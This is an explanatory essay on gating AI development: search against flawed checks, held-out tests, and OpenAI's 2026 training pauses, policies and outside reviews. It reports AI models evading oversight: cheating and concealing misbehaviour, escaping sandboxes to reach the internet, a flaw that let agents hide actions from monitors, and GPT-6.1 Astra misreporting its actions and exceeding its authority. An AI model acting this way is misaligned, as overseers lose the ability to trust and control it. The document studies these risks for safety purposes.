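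The main example is an AI that isn't ready to use the internet. If the AI is looking for a way to connect, disconnecting its computer works only if that search finds nothing. The designers have blocked the routes they thought of, but a powerful search may consider others. Even if the search fails, it has wasted computing power on something the designers never wanted. They should first try to build an AI that wouldn't misuse a connection if it had one, and then disconnect the computer anyway.

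Safeguards are therefore fallbacks. Arbital compares them to the containment shell of a nuclear power plant, which engineers build in case the core melts down, though they don't expect it to. Similarly, if an AI tries to escape, its designers should be surprised and look for the assumption that failed, even if the barrier holds.

Arbital distinguishes between directing an AI towards the right actions, limiting it so that it does no computation in an unsafe area, and opposing it by trying to stop its actions from succeeding. It recommends the first two over the third. Constraining what a search explores is a form of limiting, while a gate on what it releases is a form of opposing if the search gains by getting past it. The recommendation is therefore a reason to intervene in the search itself, even when a gate seems strong enough.

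The principle is a much stronger objection to feedback from the gate than to keeping forbidden candidates as stepping stones. A search that breeds from violent controllers in simulation isn't looking for violence if nothing rewards a controller for hitting hard. But a search that rewards controllers for passing a flawed gate is in effect looking for the flaws, even though no part of it is designed to cause harm.

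The danger also depends on how capable the search is. Yudkowsky's rule is for "sufficiently advanced" AI, which might find a route its designers never imagined. But if a bracket has only a few possible loads and the gate tests them all with accurate instruments, even a very powerful search has little to exploit.

Arbital concedes that nobody knows how to implement the principle in general, because searches that people want tend to contain searches they don't want. An AI that looks for ways to fetch coffee may, if it is clever enough, also look for ways to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Attempts to remove this motive tend to replace it with a similar one. For example, an AI that wants its off-switch to work only when people choose to press it may try to influence their choice. The company has a simpler version of the problem, because searching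 for the fastest controller that passes the force test also means searching for ways to trick the test.

### Plans that fool their evaluator

In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner applies similar reasoning to agents that make plans. Suppose an AI is meant to produce diamonds. Its *actor* proposes plans, and its *grader* predicts how many diamonds each plan would yield. If the actor's only goal is a high grade, it has a reason to look for plans that the grader badly overrates, including plans that produce no diamonds at all.

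Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about his mother judging that he works hard. They behave alike at first, but as the second child grows cleverer, he notices what else affects her judgement and works on that instead. Turner thinks it would be better to build an AI like the first child, and was about 95% confident that an equally intelligent actor could exploit any grader that people would train.

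If someone chooses the plan with the highest estimated value, that estimate is probably too high, an effect called the *optimizer's curse*. The bias grows with the number of plans compared. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the grader's errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The best-looking of ten plans is then overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations of the grader's error on average, the best of 1,000 by 3.2 and the best of a million by 4.9.

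Turner's argument is about what an agent wants once it exists. He exempts grades that people use during training, because rewarding an agent for something need not make the reward its goal. His argument therefore doesn't directly count against a company that uses its gate to choose parents. The optimizer's curse still applies, because choosing the lowest force readings favours errors whether or not anything in the search wants to deceive the gauge.

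Rohin Shah replied that Turner's alternative has much the same weakness. Someone trying to give an AI the goal of making diamonds might accidentally reward it for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds. The AI could then pursue pictures just as hard as another AI would pursue high grades. Shah also thought that a grader needn't be perfect, as long as the agent can't exploit its errors.

Turner answered that an agent with imperfect values can still produce good results, whereas one wildly overrated plan can ruin a system that always chooses the highest grade. He conceded that agents with good values also make serious mistakes, such as when the hardworking child asks a friend to operate on his brain to make him work even harder. But he thought an agent with good values would try to avoid errors of judgement, while an agent that wants high grades would look for them. He later said the remaining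 disagreement was mostly about how much effort each approach would take.

Wei Dai, another participant, was not convinced that avoiding an exhaustive search makes an agent safe. People consider only a few plans at a time, yet they still fall for scams and join cults, and a capable AI might have to consider many more plans. He also worried that developers who gave up searching for the highest-scoring plan would lose to competitors who didn't. He added that charitable funders receive proposals written to impress them and respond by making their evaluations harder to fool.

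Turner agreed that this is sensible in a world that already contains such applicants, but saw no reason to build another. This distinction is useful for the company because it can't remove every flaw from its gate, but it designs the search and can decide whether the search gains anything from exploiting those flaws.

### A check that the search never sees

The most direct remedy is to have two tests, one that the search can use any number of times and one that the company keeps for the end. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, gives a reason to expect this to help. It argues that an AI is more likely to exploit a system that checks it if that system also supplies its training signal than if the AI is trained towards a goal largely independent of the check's output.

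For the arm, the search could use a simulated hand and fifty fixed positions. The final check could use a real force gauge, different positions and a second dummy at the bench. A controller that had adapted to the fifty positions would have no special advantage in the new ones. Keeping the final check secret doesn't help detect failures under conditions that both tests leave out.

Keeping tests back from the search uses up data. Suppose the company has records of 100 independent handover situations, and a controller exceeds *L* in 5% of all such situations. If the search has seen none of the 100, a check on all of them will miss the fault 0.6% of the time. If the company gives 70 to the search and keeps 30, the final check will miss it 21% of the time. Giving all 100 to the search would leave no unseen cases to check.

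The company also has to accept that it can't learn much from a failure at the final check. If an engineer reads the results, adjusts the controller and submits it again, the engineer has become part of the search, because the results influence the next candidate even though no software connects the gate to the search. After a few rounds, the company needs a new final check.

#### Few submissions and short answers

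Suppose the company draws the final test at random and keeps it fixed, and any given unsafe controller has at most a 1% chance of passing. The engineer may submit up to five controllers and learns only whether each one passed. A pass ends the process, so the engineer resubmits only after a fail and could have chosen the whole sequence of five beforehand. Adding the five 1% limits shows that the chance of an unsafe controller passing is at most 5%, however the engineer chose them.

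This guarantee depends on the gate's answer being short. If the gate also names the first of 50 positions in which the controller failed, the engineer can react to each failure in 50 ways. Three attempts could then lead to any of 1 + 50 + 2,500 = 2,551 controllers, and the same calculation no longer gives a useful limit. A search that tries everything might come near this worst case, though an honest engineer with a decent controller may never do so.

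Short answers frustrate engineers who want to repair a fault, because "fail" gives them little idea where to look. The company can let them investigate freely with the tests used in the search and withhold the details of the final check until a later review of the controller.

#### Fresh tests

The company can also change the tests while the search is running. Suppose a controller has adapted to fifty fixed positions but hits too hard in 10% of all positions. It passes the fixed test every time, but if the company draws fifty new positions at random, it passes only about 0.5% of the time. Adapting to a particular list therefore no longer helps much. But a controller that hits too hard in only 1% of positions still passes the random test about 60% of the time.

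Changing tests makes scores harder to compare. One controller may look gentler than another only because it was tested on easier positions. The company can reduce this problem by giving every controller in a generation the same new test, but it must then retest the surviving parents. Retesting takes extra computing time in a simulator and could be very expensive with real equipment. For some tasks, such as difficult research problems, good new tests are also scarce.

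#### When the candidates know about the check

A hidden test protects less well against an agent that can work out what the test is likely to contain. The FAR AI paper predicts that exploitation will become more likely when an AI has *situational awareness*, an understanding of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. Greater ability and more computing power also make exploitation more likely. Keeping the final check out of the feedback removes one source of pressure to exploit it, but the agent may have learned elsewhere to exploit tests.

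METR saw substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its evaluation environment. METR also noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, which it found partly reassuring. OpenAI had refrained from training the model against its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, so the model had less pressure to hide its intentions there. METR thought that if OpenAI's monitors could catch these faults, they would probably also catch more worrying ones.

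OpenAI's staff had to approve the post before publication, though METR says their review changed none of its conclusions.

Developers who keep the chain of thought out of training can't use it to train away the bad intentions they find there. They may still put pressure on it indirectly if they keep revising a model until the monitors stop raising alarms. This selects for models that raise no alarms, and some of those may only be better at hiding. METR would therefore become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults. It says a traditional evaluation before deployment cannot rule out that the models have learned to evade the monitoring, because ruling this out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

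## Adding gates before public release

Suppose the robot company fits a new controller to the arms in its own workshop months before it sells any. A check before sale does not protect the people in the workshop. Similarly, staff at a company that develops large language models use a new model before the public can, and the company may keep training it in the meantime. If public release is the only gate, the coverage condition fails, because staff are already using the model without it having passed the gate.

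METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that testing a model just before release is too late to prevent some harms. Before then, a thief could steal the model or the methods behind it and use them to do harm. An employee could misuse it without anyone outside the company knowing. A model with unintended goals could sabotage research, copy itself out of the company's computers or recruit human supporters, and some of this could happen during training. METR points out that society already requires strong security from people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology, long before anyone deploys the results.

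METR also considers training harder to reverse than use. A company can end misuse that depends on public access by withdrawing the model, but after stopping a training run it still has the model on its disks, where someone can steal it. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous capabilities before many staff start using a model.

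### The case for checking at release

METR accepts that release tests make sense for cars, toys and medical devices, where the main risk is to the customer. They would also suit AI if most of the danger came from malicious users or mass adoption. METR thinks these tests can still prevent many harms, such as criminals using public access for cybercrime, and calls them probably necessary but not sufficient.

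Some harms grow with the number of users. Suppose a fault appears once in a million uses. It would appear about once every ten days among 1,000 employees who each use the model 100 times a day, but about 1,000 times a day among 100 million members of the public who each use it ten times a day. But this argument doesn't cover theft, which needs only one thief, or a break-in by an agent that a single employee started.

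A release test also examines the version that people will use, whereas further training can make an earlier result out of date. Checking one finished model takes fewer resources than checking everything that leads up to it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring of research runs needs about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI adds that tighter security has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

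A company that accepts these drawbacks may fall behind one that doesn't. OpenAI says that pausing training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards.

### Five gates in order

A developer can put a gate wherever a model gains new abilities, new access or new users.

| Gate | Evidence available | What a refusal costs |
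|---|---|---|
| Start of a training run | Forecasts, smaller runs, earlier models, tests of the sandbox | A delay to every later step, perhaps with computers standing idle |
| Access to tools and networks | The model's behaviour in sealed environments, attempts to break out | Training and tests that need the tools |
| Internal use | Alignment tests, records of the training run | The model's help with the company's own work |
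| Limited release | The record of internal use | Income from the first customers, and whatever good they would have done with the model |
| General release | The record with those customers | Income from a product whose training the company has already paid for |

Each gate offers better evidence than the one before, but the company has to take some of the risk to get it. At the first gate, the model doesn't exist yet. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it studied smaller runs. But smaller or earlier models can be poor guides to how a new one will behave. OpenAI reported in July that its previous models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while a new model often kept looking for a way out.

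The gate on tools and networks can be based on direct tests. Before OpenAI restarted its most advanced training in October, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws the exercise revealed, which a refusal based only on forecasts would have left in place.

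Internal use can give a model more access than it had in training. OpenAI now keeps its frontier training environments off the live internet, but once a model is in internal use, staff can connect it to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) therefore emphasises sandboxes during research, and alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use. Good behaviour in a sandbox does not show how a model will behave when it has access to a company's real systems.

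A limited release controls who can use a model. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws. It planned to extend access within weeks to all approved members of a programme for authorised security work. Turning those customers away would also have harmed safety, because defenders need to find flaws before attackers do.

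CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had already helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of those vulnerabilities were previously unknown. A dangerous collection of exploits could therefore exist inside OpenAI before any customer had access to the model, and vetting customers would not prevent its theft.

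### What the policies require at each gate

Large AI developers publish policies on when they will test their models and how they will respond to the results. The 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before the company can put safeguards in place. It also lists timetables for testing, such as during training and before and after deployment. Another common element is an intention to update the policy, so a company can later loosen its promise to halt.

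OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets different gates for two levels of capability. Before deploying a model that reaches the "High" level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. An internal group of safety leaders recommends what to do, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

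The rule for Critical models answers much of METR's objection, but only for models that OpenAI has recognised as Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first classified a model, Astra, as Critical on 1 September 2026, so the rule did not apply to any OpenAI model in July, when agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework by mid-August.

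On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an earlier gate. It calls for structured safety documents "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally these would be *safety cases*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

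Nobody can test a system before the training run that produces it, so the safety argument has to be about the run itself. A company might argue, for example, that the sandbox would hold a model somewhat more capable than the present one. If it repeats the check partway through, it can also use what it has learned from the run so far. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

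卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the review would work:

1. The training team writes the safety case, which covers how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk.
3. The training team answers the dissent report.
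4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run.
5. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every run that the problem affects.

Giving each reviewer a veto lets fewer unsafe runs through but stops more safe ones, as does requiring a controller to pass several tests. The vetoes add less protection if the reviewers make the same mistakes, which is likely here because they work for the same company and read the same document. A good dissent report could give the reviewers information that the training team overlooked or left out.

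The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A company that adopted it would still need separate gates for both kinds of deployment.

The European Union's AI Act focuses on models that are on the market. It excludes research, testing and development before a model is sold or put into service, but some duties begin earlier. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross a threshold of training computation. Developers of the most capable models on the market must assess risks from both development and use, keep evaluating the models and report serious incidents.

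OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets these rules and a California law. It covers models that the company has deployed externally, and covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. An employee's misuse of an unreleased model seems to fall outside it, though the *Preparedness Framework* may still apply.

| Gate | *Preparedness Framework* | September 2026 proposal | EU AI Act |
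|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a training run | Safeguards if the model is Critical | Safety documents before the run starts or continues | Notice to the Commission for very large models |
| Tools and networks | Safeguards if the model is Critical | Stronger sandboxes, live monitoring, automatic pauses | No separate gate |
| Internal use | Safeguards if the model is Critical | Outside its scope | Few duties if the model never reaches the market |
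| Limited or general release | Safeguards if the model is High or Critical | Outside its scope | Risk assessment and documentation, with duties that continue afterwards |

The continuing duties matter because a model can change after it passes a gate. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that EU rules require OpenAI to consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do, or if new connections to other software increase the risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A model could therefore go through several versions in six months.

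### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in 2026, usually at the gate that controls access to tools and networks. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what could resume. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold.

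Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and evaluation that used tools. It concentrated on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools in models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra went through several of these gates within weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that the model might be Critical and required monitoring whenever it used tools. By 18 August, the strictest security rules applied to it, and many of its training runs and tests were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to safer systems, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, more than three weeks after it had first tightened its controls. Two days later, it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited set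 of organisations.

The next pause came on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement to 23 October, three weeks after the restart. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported that their pilot review earlier in the year found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

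How quickly a run is paused depends more on how quickly people respond than on how quickly the system can stop it. OpenAI says its "Control Room" can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. But the procedure it described in August aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of spotting suspicious activity, then gives staff another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore have about an hour before anyone gives the order. The September proposal would pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. That would help if nobody is watching, but not if someone acknowledges the alert and misjudges it, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

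At the first gate, Anthropic also delayed the *pretraining* of new advanced models by six weeks, according to TechCrunch. Pretraining is the long first stage in which models learn to predict text. Anthropic said it made the decision independently of any safety incidents.

### Outside checks and capability thresholds

At the early gates, the company that wants to pass holds most of the evidence. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says METR will make two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

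Apollo will send a team of six for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that models don't show it in demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The third can be checked only after internal use has begun, so it is better suited to deciding whether to continue that use than whether to allow it in the first place.

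Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's Slack. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them over time.

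Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Readers would then know that the report has a gap, though not what is missing.

Outsiders could also review a company at fixed intervals. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans for regular assessments of the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time. Such a review can include a model that has passed one gate but not yet reached the next.

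OpenAI has since proposed gates that depend on what a model can do. In a post that the press covered on 1 December 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies should have to show that they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses each set capability threshold. They would base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text (lower is better). At the first threshold, companies would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models, which OpenAI finds harder as models become more capable.

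Perplexity suits an early gate because a developer can measure it during pretraining, before the model uses any tools. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing the threshold. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

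### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model did not always disclose its actions accurately and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that it sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It did worse than GPT-6 Astra on both counts. It was not one of the models whose training OpenAI had paused a week earlier.

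The final gate caught these faults before they reached any customer. OpenAI also lost fairly little from the refusal, because GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than a month and OpenAI could keep selling it.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. This suggests a lower bar for internal use, which may be reasonable for a model that misreports its work, since trained staff can check it and fewer people rely on it. A lower bar is less reasonable for a model that exceeds its authority, because the damage it can do depends on what it can access. Inside the company, that may include code and infrastructure that no customer could give it. The internal gate should be at least as strict as the public one for this fault.

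OpenAI also hopes to use the same *base model* for more reinforcement learning and for future GPT-6 models. The base model is the model after pretraining but before reinforcement learning. In evolutionary terms, OpenAI would be discarding a candidate and breeding again from its parent. This is closer to the death penalty than to FI-2Pop, which breeds from the forbidden candidate itself. GPT-6.1 Astra would itself become a stepping stone only if OpenAI trained it further or used what it produced.

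Going back to the parent model removes a fault only if the fault arose later. If reinforcement learning taught the model to exceed its authority, a new run with better rewards could avoid the problem. If the tendency was already in the base model, it could return in every descendant. OpenAI could investigate by repeating the later training in several versions from the same base and comparing how often each model exceeds its authority.

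The chance that at least one faulty model gets through the final gate also grows with each new run. OpenAI will presumably use what it learned from this failure to change the next run, so it would need new tests to tell whether a later model had really improved.

A rejected model can influence later ones even if nobody trains it further. A developer may use it to write training data or to grade other models' answers, and a model that overlooks its own unauthorised actions might give high grades to similar actions by other models. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI's September proposal asks developers to make every later use of a misaligned model easy to trace, so that they can remove the effects if necessary. Without such a record, OpenAI could keep GPT-6.1 Astra from every customer and still pass some of its behaviour on to a model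 it does release.
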